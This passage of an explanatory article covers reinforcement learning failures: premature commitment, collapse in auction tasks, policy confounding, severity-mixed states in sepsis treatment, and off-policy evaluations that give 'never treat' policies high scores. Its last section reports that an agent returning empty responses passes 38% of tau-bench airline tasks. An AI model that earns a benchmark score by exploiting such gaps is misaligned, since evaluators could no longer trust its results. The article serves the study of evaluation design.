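Neither example involves sampling noise. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that such delays don't require an unlucky start either. They construct multi-step tasks where the number of updates needed to converge grows at least exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), even with exact gradients and a benign starting policy.

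Noise can also make training commit to one action by chance. Lattimore analyses a problem with two good actions of nearly equal value and many much worse ones. Probability soon shifts from the bad actions to the two good ones, but unless the learning rate is tiny, one of the two ends up with almost all of it, more or less at random. The safe learning rate shrinks with the square of the difference in value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two best actions differ by 0.01, the safe rate is on the order of 0.0001, ignoring constants and logarithms. A companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), proves a guarantee for ordinary step-by-step updates under a similar condition, which Lattimore calls disappointing.

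These results are compatible with *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), which proves that the policy converges to the best action with probability 1 at any fixed learning rate, provided that no two actions have equal value. The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes. In these idealised problems, a policy that settles on a wrong action will eventually leave it, but training can easily end first.

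Many policy-gradient methods subtract a reference value, the baseline, from each return before updating the policy, and this value also affects how quickly the agent settles on one action. If the baseline for the machine is −60, even a breakdown, at −50, counts as better than expected, so any action the agent tries becomes more likely. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this committal behaviour. The paper compares two baselines that give equally noisy gradients. With the lower one, policies quickly became deterministic and sometimes settled on the wrong action. A high baseline has the opposite effect because most returns fall below it, which makes the action the agent just took less likely.

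Engineers usually respond to premature commitment with an entropy bonus, which adds τ times the policy entropy to the reward. Policy entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are, so the bonus limits how strongly the agent can favour one action. Garg and colleagues point out that the bonus also changes the best policy. With τ = 10, the best policy runs the machine on only 77% of healthy days and earns about 6.3 a day. With τ = 2, it earns 8.77 a day, close to the maximum of 8.8, but the smaller bonus protects less against premature commitment.

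Mei and Osband instead reduce the weight of updates from rare actions that do worse than average, and prove that this helps the policy escape faster when each state has its own parameters. They also found a counterexample with shared parameters in which their method can get stuck. In an image-labelling test with a shared network, however, it still recovered from bad starts faster than the standard method.

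### Auctions where losing earns nothing

In the machine example every action earns or loses something. Some tasks have a whole range of actions that all earn exactly zero, and an agent that strays into that range may stop receiving any signal. The auction experiments by Kumar and colleagues are the clearest demonstration. Against a rival who bids h, an agent that values the item at v earns

- 0 if it bids less than h
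- v − a if its bid a is higher.

The most profitable bid is just above h, but profit drops sharply below h. An agent that starts with a high bid earns more as it lowers the bid, until one update takes the bid below h.

Each episode had five auctions against a rival who always bid 5. The agent paid for each win immediately but received the value of the advertising slots only at the end. In the state Kumar and colleagues later examined, each slot was worth 10, so bidding just above 5 every time would earn almost 25. An initial bid of 10 would roughly break even. REINFORCE multiplies each update by the return that followed, so if an agent loses every auction in a batch of 50 episodes, its return is zero and the update is exactly zero.

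Each configuration ran with three random seeds for 500 rounds of training. REINFORCE at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ improved briefly and then collapsed in all three runs. At 10⁻⁶, two runs collapsed and the third stayed at low reward, and at 10⁻⁵ no run ever reached an average reward of 1. The actor-critic collapses described earlier happened at 10⁻⁸, and the same method collapsed much sooner at 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁹ it did not collapse, but it learned so slowly that it may not have reached the point where it would.

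The collapsed policies earned almost nothing, so the agents failed to learn, and the collapse is little evidence about ignored features. Against a rival who always bids 5, the same bid is right nearly every time, so these agents moved from one nearly constant policy towards a worse one.

Kumar and colleagues tried several fixes. First, they started the bids above the threshold, as in all the runs just described. With ordinary initialization, 17 of 18 REINFORCE runs earned exactly zero throughout. Second, they replaced ReLU, the function that turned the network's output into a bid, with softplus. ReLU is flat below zero and passes no gradient there, while softplus curves smoothly. Third, they capped the size of each update.

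| Fix, with bids starting above the threshold | REINFORCE runs that collapsed | Actor-critic runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 18 | 6 of 9 |
| Smooth output | 0 of 18 | 0 of 9 |
| Capped updates | 0 of 18 | 2 of 9 |
| Both | 0 of 18 | 5 of 9 |

The rows used different learning rates and training lengths, so the last row does not show that the two fixes interfere with each other. Six of the nine actor-critic runs with smooth output avoided collapse but made little progress. In a longer comparison at higher learning rates, all six collapsed. REINFORCE with both fixes did much better, reaching a reward of around 20 in all runs at the two larger update sizes.

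A learned baseline did not change the outcomes in the first row, but it did reduce sudden drops in reward with smooth output and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. A baseline can help while the agent still wins sometimes, because losing bids then count as worse than expected. Once the agent always loses, there are no better outcomes to compare them with.

### When the critic ranks actions wrongly

Smaller updates don't help if they move the policy in the wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues examined one actor-critic agent shortly before it collapsed, in a state where it had won one slot and had two auctions left. They estimated by simulation that a losing bid was worth about 10 and a winning bid just above 5 was worth about 15. The critic's estimates implied values of 0 and −5, which ranked losing above winning.

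The policy may have collapsed because the critic had apparently learned nothing about the reward that arrives at the end of the episode. The slot the agent had already won would yield 10 at that point, even if the agent lost both remaining auctions, but the critic estimated the future return at about 0.001. Winning therefore looked like a cost of 5 with no benefit, so the actor lowered its bids. This evidence comes from one state in one rerun of the experiment, so it shows a possible cause of collapse but not how common that cause is.

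In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) found a similar weakness across several agents in a simulated broker task. The broker trades in the open market to offset its clients' orders, and the best trading rate for every state is known from earlier mathematical work. Wong and Campajola derived a reward for each step from the broker's total payoff and checked it numerically. They then trained PPO with five random seeds for four million steps each, allowing trading rates from −100 to 100, and compared its trades with the known solution.

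When the only client was an informed trader, whose orders follow a known rule, the agents' root-mean-square error was about 5.5. Adding clients with random orders raised it to about 20, and the agents lost 7.06 on average, whereas the known solution earned 0.13. The test favoured PPO because Wong and Campajola kept the best saved version from each run.

The network was probably large enough to represent the correct actions. A network of the same size, trained directly on those actions, had an error of about 2, even when its own trades determined what happened next. That check left out the random orders, so it does not quite prove that the network could represent the correct actions with them included. But the correct action at any given moment is a weighted sum of the state variables, and the random orders add only one more term.

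The critic is a more likely cause. It explained about 93% of the variance in returns between states. But when Wong and Campajola compared two trading rates 20 units apart in each of 120 states, the critic's estimates agreed with simulation on the better rate in only 51.7% of cases, close to chance. An episode has 5,000 decisions, so a critic can predict whether an episode is going well while capturing almost nothing about the effect of a single trade. Reward shaping based on the exact solution brought no reliable improvement.

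These agents failed to learn the task even though the reward was correct, but the study does not establish that they collapsed onto one action. A large error could come from either a constant trading rate or one that fluctuates wildly.

### Do Q-learning agents narrow their choices less?

Q-learning estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting probabilities directly, so the factor p(1 − p) does not appear in its updates. Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster compared the two approaches in *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (2022). They averaged each agent's action probabilities over a fixed set of states before computing entropy, so entropy is low when the same few actions dominate for everyone and high when a policy confidently picks different actions for different people.

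In their simplest test, agents labeled images of handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The policy-gradient and Q-learning agents took about the same time to reach good performance. But for most of training, the policy-gradient agent never predicted 2, 7 or 8.

The update rules explain the difference. After a correct guess, the policy-gradient agent raises the score of that label and lowers the scores of all the others. This affects other images too, because the digits share pixels. After a wrong guess it changes nothing, since the reward is 0. Labels that earn rewards early therefore become more likely on every image, and the agent can't earn a reward for a label it has stopped trying. Q-learning changes only the score of the label it tried, and a wrong guess normally lowers that score, which makes the agent more likely to try other labels.

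Dereventsov and colleagues also found that DQN kept a wider spread of actions than PPO and another actor-critic method, in simulated music recommendation, advertising and behavioural advice tasks with up to 100 actions. They deliberately left out entropy bonuses, so the gap may be smaller in practice. The digit agent recovered by the end of training, so its result is evidence of temporary narrowing rather than permanent collapse. Q-learning is not always better, since DQN did worse than PPO at the highest penalty in the bearing experiment.

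### Decisions that come up rarely

An agent can also lack evidence about an action because it rarely faces the situation that calls for that action. In Flatland, departures are rare, and trains use the same "forward" command to depart and to move along the track. A single network therefore learns what "forward" does mostly from trains that have already left, much as the machine agent learns about running mostly from days when the machine is healthy.

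To fix this, Castagna and colleagues propose splitting the agent into two policies. The dispatching policy takes as input how crowded the network is and where a new train's route would conflict with others, and chooses only between dispatching the train and waiting. Once a train has left, the routing policy chooses whether the train follows its planned path, takes another or stops. Each policy has its own inputs and parameters, so training on routing decisions can no longer overwrite what the agent has learned about dispatching.

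Castagna and colleagues tested the system on 50 episodes at each of five levels, ranging from 7 to 80 trains. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations, and on average no more than four per episode ended in deadlock. The comparison methods got fewer trains to their destinations at high densities, although the earlier learned method was designed for trains of mixed speeds and here had to handle a uniform, more congested timetable.

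They also replaced each half, dispatching and routing, with a simple greedy rule. Greedy dispatching with learned routing did as well as the full system with up to 10 trains, when nearly every train can leave at once. In heavier traffic, its deadlock rate rose to about that of the fully greedy system. Learned dispatching with greedy routing reduced deadlocks by holding trains back. Both learned halves therefore contribute in dense traffic.

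It is less clear that separating the decisions fixed the learning problem. Castagna and colleagues used a search algorithm to find good decisions and trained the two policies to imitate them, rather than using policy gradients. They discarded data from trains that never arrived. The dispatcher first learned from a hand-written rule that delays any train with an immediate conflict. This imitation supplies examples of good departures directly, so it could have helped even without the separation. They did not train a single combined network in the same way for comparison. The dispatcher is also too cautious when traffic is light, and in heavy traffic it holds some trains until they no longer have time to finish.

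## Why does an agent stop using features it was given?

An agent that stops exploring may never learn what a feature is for. An agent can also learn to use a feature and later stop using it, because following a good policy makes the feature unnecessary.

Suppose the machine now becomes worn on the tenth morning after each service and stays worn until the next one. The agent receives both the day number and the sensor reading. The right schedule is to service the machine on days 10, 20 and 30, and the agent can follow it from the day number alone. If the maintenance crew is away on day 20, an agent that uses the sensor services the machine on day 21, while one that uses only the day number runs it worn from day 21 to day 29, losing 50 a day, or 450 in total.

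An agent's policy determines which situations it meets, and within those situations some features become predictable from others. A neural network can ignore the predictable features without losing reward, until something takes the agent outside those situations. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

### A maze where location replaces memory

The main example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent always sees its location, but it sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to remember it. At the far end, it earns 1 for reaching the goal of the same colour and loses 1 for reaching the other. It also loses 0.1 for each step.

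In one maze, a trained agent moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then takes the shortest route to the goal. The two routes don't overlap, so after the first step the agent's location reveals which signal it saw. To test whether agents rely on their location, Suau and colleagues trained them in this maze and then tested them with ice in the middle, which made them slip from one route to the other. The correct goal still matched the signal, and agents could have reached the same cells without the ice. PPO agents that slipped could no longer choose the correct goal.

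A state representation Φ is the part of the full state s that the agent keeps. Φ is Markov if it is enough to predict the reward and the next Φ for every state and action. In the maze, that requires both the location and the signal. Φ is π-Markov if it is enough to make these predictions for the states that policy π visits and the actions π takes there. Under the trained policy, location alone is π-Markov after the first step.

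A representation is confounded by π if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of the next Φ. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives by following π. The "do" on the right side means that something places the agent there regardless of its past. An agent that walks to the green goal under its usual policy always earns 1, whereas an agent placed there may earn 1 or lose 1, depending on the signal.

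Suau and colleagues point out that if a policy keeps the agent standing at the start, a representation with no features is π-Markov. A do-nothing policy can therefore make every feature unnecessary to the network. This applies less to most operational tasks, because machines wear and customers arrive whatever the agent does.

Suau and colleagues also tested how the PPO agent's use of the signal changed during training. They switched the remembered signal from green to purple in the agent's input and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the upper right corner, close to the goals. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the starting position.

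Policy confounding does not depend on memory. In a second maze, called Diversion, the agent sees its current row and column, and the best route stays in the top row. PPO agents did well but failed when a barrier forced them into the bottom row.

DQN agents coped with the changes in all the mazes. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that can still include trips made under earlier policies. When Suau and colleagues shrank the buffer in the Frozen T-Maze from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN also began to fail on the ice. Keeping 10% of its actions random fixed this. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones protected PPO too, but added randomness did not help in a third maze, Key2Door.

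Suau and colleagues designed these mazes to expose the problem, but they do not establish how common it is in realistic tasks. Random demand and unexpected breakdowns regularly push an operational agent off its usual path, which should give it some protection. A simulator that always starts with the same stock and follows the same timetable provides less of this protection.

### How the advantage function slows the habit

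In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a version in which the agent sees its location and whether it has the key. The agent starts near the key, so it nearly always has the key by the time it reaches location 6, next to the door. It can therefore learn to walk to the door whether or not it has the key.

Policy-gradient methods can weight an update by the action's expected return, Q, or by its advantage over the situation's average value. Suau shows that the advantage equals

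A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ)) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

Here P(s, a | Φ) is how often this state and action occur among the cases that are the same under Φ, and Q̃ is the average Q of the other cases. Common cases therefore get small weights. The table shows the values at location 6 if the agent keeps only its location.

| Chance of taking the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
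|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q as the weight, moving right gets 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. Each ordinary trip therefore reinforces moving right at full strength, and trips without the key never discourage it. With the advantage as the weight, the reinforcement from ordinary trips almost disappears as the policy improves. This probably matters more than the large negative weight in the last column, because by the last row only about one visit in a thousand occurs without the key. The two weightings give the same update on average, so the difference matters only because training uses limited batches of experience.

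PPO and REINFORCE agents trained on advantages did well in altered versions of all three mazes, while agents trained on Q did badly. PPO normally uses advantages, so this seems to contradict its earlier failures. Suau attributes those failures to a step in most PPO software that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. In a batch made up only of location-6 visits with the key, under the policy in the last row, rescaling would raise the weight of 0.006 to about 0.33. In the altered Key2Door maze, PPO agents failed with rescaling and succeeded without it.

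The advantage may also help indirectly. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using several routes, whereas agents trained on Q settled on one route for each signal. Varying the route itself protects against policy confounding, so the advantage may preserve the feature mainly by delaying the point at which the agent settles on one route. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

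### Mixed states can favour doing nothing

In the mazes, the network merged situations that needed different actions. Designers can do the same before training starts, by making features too coarse.

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), Liu, Greenstein and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent to treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using records of 21,189 intensive-care stays. Every four hours, the agent chose a dose of fluids and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned only from clinicians' past decisions. Liu and colleagues concluded that when one state contains both mildly and severely ill patients, the learned policy is biased towards too little treatment.

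An invented example with 1,000 patients in one state shows why.

| Group | Patients | Share that doctors treat | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 900 | 10% | 97% | 98% |
| Severely ill | 100 | 90% | 70% | 40% |

Doctors treat 90 mildly ill and 90 severely ill patients, and 83.5% of them survive. They leave 810 mildly ill and 10 severely ill patients untreated, and 97.3% of those survive. An agent that can't tell mild from severe illness will conclude that withholding treatment is better. But treating all 1,000 patients would save 943, while treating none would save 922. Treating only the severely ill would save 952.

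The bias towards inaction arises because the doctors took severity into account and the agent's state leaves it out. An agent that tried both actions at random on these 1,000 patients would find 94.3% survival with treatment and 92.2% without, and would treat everyone, so averaging alone doesn't produce the bias. Maintenance records could mislead an agent in the same way if crews mostly service the machines that already look close to failure.

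Liu and colleagues changed how they grouped patients by using canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted combinations of one set of variables that correlate as strongly as possible with another set. The first set contained physiological measurements and the past 12 hours of treatment. The second contained the clinician's next action, whether the patient survived, and a sepsis severity label. They then sorted the records into 200 states using the five strongest combinations. They included treatment history because two patients with the same blood pressure can be in very different condition if only one is on vasopressors.

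After the change, patients with and without septic shock (the most severe form of sepsis) fell into separate states more often. When they still shared a state, clinicians had given them more similar vasopressor doses than before. This is good evidence that the states became less mixed, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some mixing remains. The evidence that the bias shrank is weaker, because they compared the states before and after the change, not the treatments each version recommended. The final policy's fluid doses were still closer to minimal treatment than to clinicians' practice overall. But it gave the highest doses to patients in septic shock more often than clinicians did, so it did respond to severity. We can't tell from records alone whether its lower doses elsewhere were a mistake.

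### Features that are noisy, late or badly scaled

An agent may also be right to ignore a feature that is too unreliable or too late to change the best action. If the machine's sensor gives the wrong reading on more than about 31% of days, running the machine is the better choice even after a "worn" reading. A sensor that reports a day late is useless in the original example, because each day's condition is independent of the last. A poorly scaled feature, as in the earlier example, still contains the information, but the agent is slow to use it.

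Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, provides controlled evidence on noise, though from synthetic puzzles. In one puzzle, binary digits form a number, and the agent earns a reward if the finished number is divisible by 5. The agent chooses about half of the digits, and the rest are random. To choose well, it must track the remainder, which it never sees directly. This is more like inferring wear from past vibration readings than reading a sensor.

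Allchin added a channel that showed the true remainder 10% of the time and a random symbol otherwise. If the channel has one symbol for each remainder, it is correct 28% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With this channel, PPO agents reached 90% of the best achievable success rate, while agents without it averaged 50% in one set of runs and 72% in another. A single reading carried little information, but these agents had a recurrent network, which can combine readings over time. Noise alone therefore does not necessarily make an agent stop using a feature. Allchin tested no positive level below 10%, so it is unclear how weak a signal agents can still use.

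Evidence on timing is less direct, because a policy can adapt poorly to irregular timing without having dropped any particular feature. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a 2026 simulated trial, examined the common practice of forcing irregular clinical decisions into fixed time intervals. The resulting policies suited only those intervals, and retrospective evaluation on data processed in the same way did not reveal the weakness. Liu and colleagues also used fixed four-hour windows and filled gaps by carrying the last reading forward, so some of their agent's inputs may have been out of date.

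### Removing features from trained policies

Ablation, or removing a feature and measuring the effect, is a more direct test. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied it to a PPO policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within five days. The policy receives the weekday, the stock at each remaining shelf life and any pending orders. Gross set the input weights of one feature at a time to zero, without retraining, and calculated the exact probability that stock would run out within 200 steps, or 100 days.

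The complete policy ran out of stock with a probability of 2.9%. Removing the count of the freshest stock raised this to roughly 33%, and removing the count of the next freshest raised it to about 29%. Removing pending orders had no effect. Removing the weekday or the count for either of the two oldest groups of stock slightly reduced the probability.

Gross suggests that the policy learned to infer what it needed about pending orders from the stock. A simpler explanation may be that the pending-order feature adds no information, because under the model's rules each order arrives before the next ordering decision and is already included in the latest stock count.

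The weekday result is more surprising, because average demand ranges from 1.75 units on Saturday to 8 on Wednesday and the policy can't order at weekends. A network could infer the weekday from the age of the stock, much as the maze agent inferred the signal from its location, but Gross did not test this. After a weekend without orders, the two freshest stock counts are both zero on Monday morning, and this gap moves into older stock as the week goes on.

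The large effects also need careful interpretation. A policy whose input for its freshest stock is always set to zero should order more and run out less often, but this one ran out far more often. The test therefore measures how a trained network responds to a false zero. Measuring the feature's value would require training a new agent without it.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examined a policy that reached the highest possible survival rate on a sepsis benchmark, 87.5%. Of the 47 features, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important in 93.4% of states. Gross warns that the policy may simply continue or adjust the last dose, and could fail on patients whose previous dose doesn't match their condition.

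This looks like policy confounding, with the agent using the previous dose as a proxy for the patient's illness. Training may have encouraged this, because the network first imitated an optimal policy and then a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal action during PPO training, so the agent never saw what follows a wrong dose. Liu and colleagues added treatment history to separate patients with similar measurements, so the same feature can help distinguish states and also give the agent a shortcut. However, Gross has not shown that the policy fails, and a feature can rank first in most states while others still influence the dose.

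Neither ablation varied a feature's scale, noise or delay, so there is little evidence that these faults make agents drop useful features in operational tasks. A good test would train the same agent repeatedly on one task, changing only the scale, error rate or delay of a single feature between runs.

### Information the network holds but does not act on

When a feature has no effect on an agent's actions, the network may have failed to extract the information, or it may hold the information without using it. Allchin separates these cases by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the hidden state from the network's internal activity. In a perception gap, the probe predicts the state poorly, even though a network of the same design can learn it when trained on the correct answers. In a planning gap, the probe predicts the state well, but the agent still chooses badly.

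The agent showed a perception gap on a puzzle based on the check digit in product barcodes. Its success rate was 82 percentage points below the best achievable, and the probe was only 3 points more accurate than always guessing the most common state. In another puzzle, where the string had to end in 1000, the agent reached 41% of the best achievable success rate, but the probe beat guessing by 62 points. Both agents performed badly, and their rewards alone would not have shown that they failed in different ways.

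Even in a planning gap, the agent may make some use of the information. Allchin tested this on a similar puzzle by editing the network's activity to represent a different state and checking whether the preferred action changed as expected. Across five training runs, the action changed as expected in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. Three runs were clearly above the random level. In the other two, the probe could read the state from the network, but there was no sign that the state it read guided the agent's choice.

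## Why can an evaluation give a do-nothing policy a high score?

Suppose an auditor grades the machine's agent by the share of mornings on which it chose the right action. "Always run" is right whenever the machine is healthy, so it scores 90%, even though it earns only 4 a day out of a possible 8.8. The high score comes from the auditor's metric, and the reward itself may be correct.

Evaluations of medical and customer-service agents have had similar flaws. Researchers who judge a treatment policy from old hospital records learn only from patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. The patients who received no treatment were mostly the healthier ones, so a policy of never treating anyone can score well. In a well-known customer-service test, the agent was supposed to refuse many of the requests, so an agent that never did anything passed those.

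### Judging a treatment policy from old records

Nobody can ethically try an unproven sepsis policy on patients just to see what happens. Researchers instead use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of decisions made under another. The most common technique is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, define the weight of patient i as

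wᵢ = ∏ₖ π(aₖ | sₖ) / π_b(aₖ | sₖ).

Here aₖ is the treatment that the patient received at decision k, and sₖ is the patient's state at that point. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment, and the denominator is the probability that the clinicians would. The symbol ∏ means that the ratios for all of a patient's decisions are multiplied together. Weighted importance sampling then estimates the value of the new policy as

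V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the patient's outcome, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death.

In an invented example, doctors made one treatment decision for each of 100 patients. They left 10 untreated, of whom 9 lived, and treated the other 90, of whom 63 lived. The records don't show how ill anyone was, so the estimated probability of going untreated is 0.1 for every patient. An evaluation of a never-treat policy gives each untreated patient a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each treated patient a weight of 0. The estimated survival rate is (9 × 10)/(10 × 10) = 90%. An evaluation of the doctors' own policy gives every patient a weight of 1, and the estimated survival rate is 72%. Never treating anyone appears to save 18 more patients in every hundred only because the doctors withheld treatment from people who were likely to live anyway.

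Patient states that mix mild and severe cases can bias learning towards inaction, and they therefore bias evaluation in the same direction. Recording severity helps in principle. Suppose half of the 100 patients were severely ill, and the untreated group consisted of nine mildly ill patients who lived and one severely ill patient who died. Doctors then withheld treatment from 18% of the mildly ill and 2% of the severely ill, so each untreated mildly ill patient gets a weight of 5.6 and the severely ill patient gets a weight of 50. The estimated survival under never treating drops from 90% to 50%.

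That correction depends almost entirely on the one severely ill patient who went untreated. If that patient had lived and one of the others had died, the estimate would have been 94%. If doctors had treated every severely ill patient, the records would contain no evidence about leaving such patients untreated, and the estimate would describe only the mildly ill.

Researchers use the effective sample size to detect this kind of dependence. Sun and Tang calculate it as (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². In the example, it is 10 without the severity data and 3.6 with it.

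Real hospital stays involve many decisions, which makes the problem much worse. When the policy being evaluated is deterministic, any patient whose treatment departed from it even once gets a weight of zero. If the policy agrees with the doctors on 80% of decisions, it has about a 41% chance of matching them throughout a stay with four decisions, but only a 5.5% chance in a stay with 13. Patients with short stays are therefore overrepresented in the estimate, and they are often not typical.

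Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed both problems using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They trained a policy to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours, then compared it with the clinicians' policy, random doses, and never giving either treatment. Never treating appeared to be the best of the four according to one weighted estimator.

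The test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients, so the problem of small samples isn't limited to unusual policies.

A second estimator, which also used a model of patient outcomes, scored the learned policy higher than the clinicians. Gottesman and colleagues don't trust that result either, because the model's estimates were too high. On the scale they used, saving every patient after a stay of average length would score about 50, but the model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70.

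They also tested a simpler check that other researchers had used, which plots mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, the policy seems right. Never treating also passes this check, because the difference is then the dose the patient received, and patients who received small doses were less ill to begin with. Random doses produced a similar curve. For vasopressors, the curves for the learned, random and never-treat policies were indistinguishable.

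### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Researchers argued publicly about this weakness in the evaluation of the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system published in 2018 that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. In a 2019 critique, Jeter, Josef and colleagues reported that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most repetitions of the evaluation. They suspected that whatever inflated the zero-drug score also inflated the AI Clinician's score.

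The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the zero-drug score is misleading, because the method discards every patient who received a drug and so evaluates the policy on the healthiest patients. But they denied that their own policy benefits from the same bias. On average, the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors give. They argued that if a bias towards healthy, untreated patients had shaped the policy, it would mostly recommend giving nothing.

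That is good evidence that the AI Clinician is not a do-nothing policy. It is weaker evidence that its score is sound, because a policy doesn't have to resemble "never treat" to be judged on an unusual group of patients. Any policy that often disagrees with the doctors has this problem, as the 25 matching patients in the experiment by Gottesman and colleagues show. (Komorowski and Celi were among the authors of that paper too.)

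Komorowski and colleagues also point out that the clinicians' policy is closer to giving no drugs than the AI Clinician is, yet scores lowest of the three. They conclude that resembling the zero-drug policy doesn't raise a score. But the method evaluates only the clinicians' policy on all patients with nearly equal weights. If selecting unusual patients inflates the other two scores, the clinicians' policy should score lowest regardless of which policy it resembles.

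Their evidence on coverage has a similar gap, because it measures agreement on single decisions and not across a patient's whole treatment. They restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors gave reasonably often, which keeps it from recommending treatments that nobody has tried. In 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation. But the average patient in their data had about 14 decisions, and even with 50% agreement at each one, all 14 would match for only about one patient in 16,000.

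The critics' analysis also had problems. Jeter and colleagues used their own model and a sample of 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. If they ran the zero-drug comparison on that sample, it included no completely untreated patients, so the explanation in the reply can't be quite right for their result. The score may instead have come from patients who went without drugs for most of their stay. Either way, the zero-drug result is a strong reason to doubt the evaluation method, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician gives bad treatment. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and say the system is far from ready to direct care.

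### Sepsis evaluation since then

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) chose not to report these estimates in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*. They explain that a policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients would get a misleadingly high score. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so these patients get weights close to zero, and most of the deaths barely affect the score. The researchers instead judged their policy by whether it made medical sense, which avoids the bias but doesn't estimate how many patients would live.

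Other researchers still use importance sampling, but with more safeguards. Sun and Tang assembled 18,377 intensive-care stays, with a mortality rate of 5.9%, and reserved 15% of them for testing. They limited extreme weights and mixed a little of the clinicians' behaviour into each learned policy, so that a single disagreement with the clinicians would not remove a patient from the estimate. They also rejected candidate policies whose effective sample size on validation data fell below a chosen minimum.

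Sun and Tang score survival as 100 and death as 0, and the clinicians' policy scores 94.09. One policy, trained and tested on four-hour intervals, scored 94.92 with an effective sample size of 162. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 92.5 to 96.7, so the policy may be no better than the clinicians'. Another policy scored 96.88 with an effective sample size of 2.19, which Sun and Tang flag as too low. Among the candidate policies on validation data, estimates were also close to 100 when the effective sample size was small, and fell as it grew. When about 94% of patients survive, a policy can approach a perfect score just by matching the clinicians' actions for a few survivors.

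These safeguards make a misleading score easier to notice. But the clinicians' policy is the only baseline in the main comparison, so readers can't tell how a policy of never treating would have scored under the same rules. If it also scored around 95, a learned policy's 94.92 would mean very little.

Better statistics for one set of records may not be enough either, since retrospective evaluation also missed the weakness in the simulated trial of fixed time intervals. Researchers can run "never treat" in a simulator and count the deaths. But that count is only as accurate as the simulator's model of what happens to untreated patients, and few records show this for severely ill patients because doctors rarely leave them untreated.

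### Customer-service tasks where nothing should happen

Tau-bench tests language-model agents that handle customer requests. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and can change a database, for example by rebooking a flight. The original version mainly checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. For some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's reply contains a required piece of information.

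Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent checks the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty response leaves it unchanged too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

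The retail figure may be slightly lower. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent can pass 5 of 115 retail tasks (about 4%) by doing nothing. This count includes only tasks that require neither a database change nor any particular answer, which might explain the difference. To check whether the grading was lax in general, Zhang and colleagues corrupted one database change or one required answer in a successful conversation. The score fell from 1 to 0 each time. The scoring program therefore works correctly, and the do-nothing agent passes because some tasks require neither a change nor a particular answer.

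The 38% can be compared only with scores on the same tasks. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists 50 tasks in the original airline set, so 38% is 19 tasks. The same project's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard appears to use that set, since every score is a multiple of 2 percentage points. It has 26 entries, all from models released in 2025. The best entry scored 56%, and half scored below 38%.

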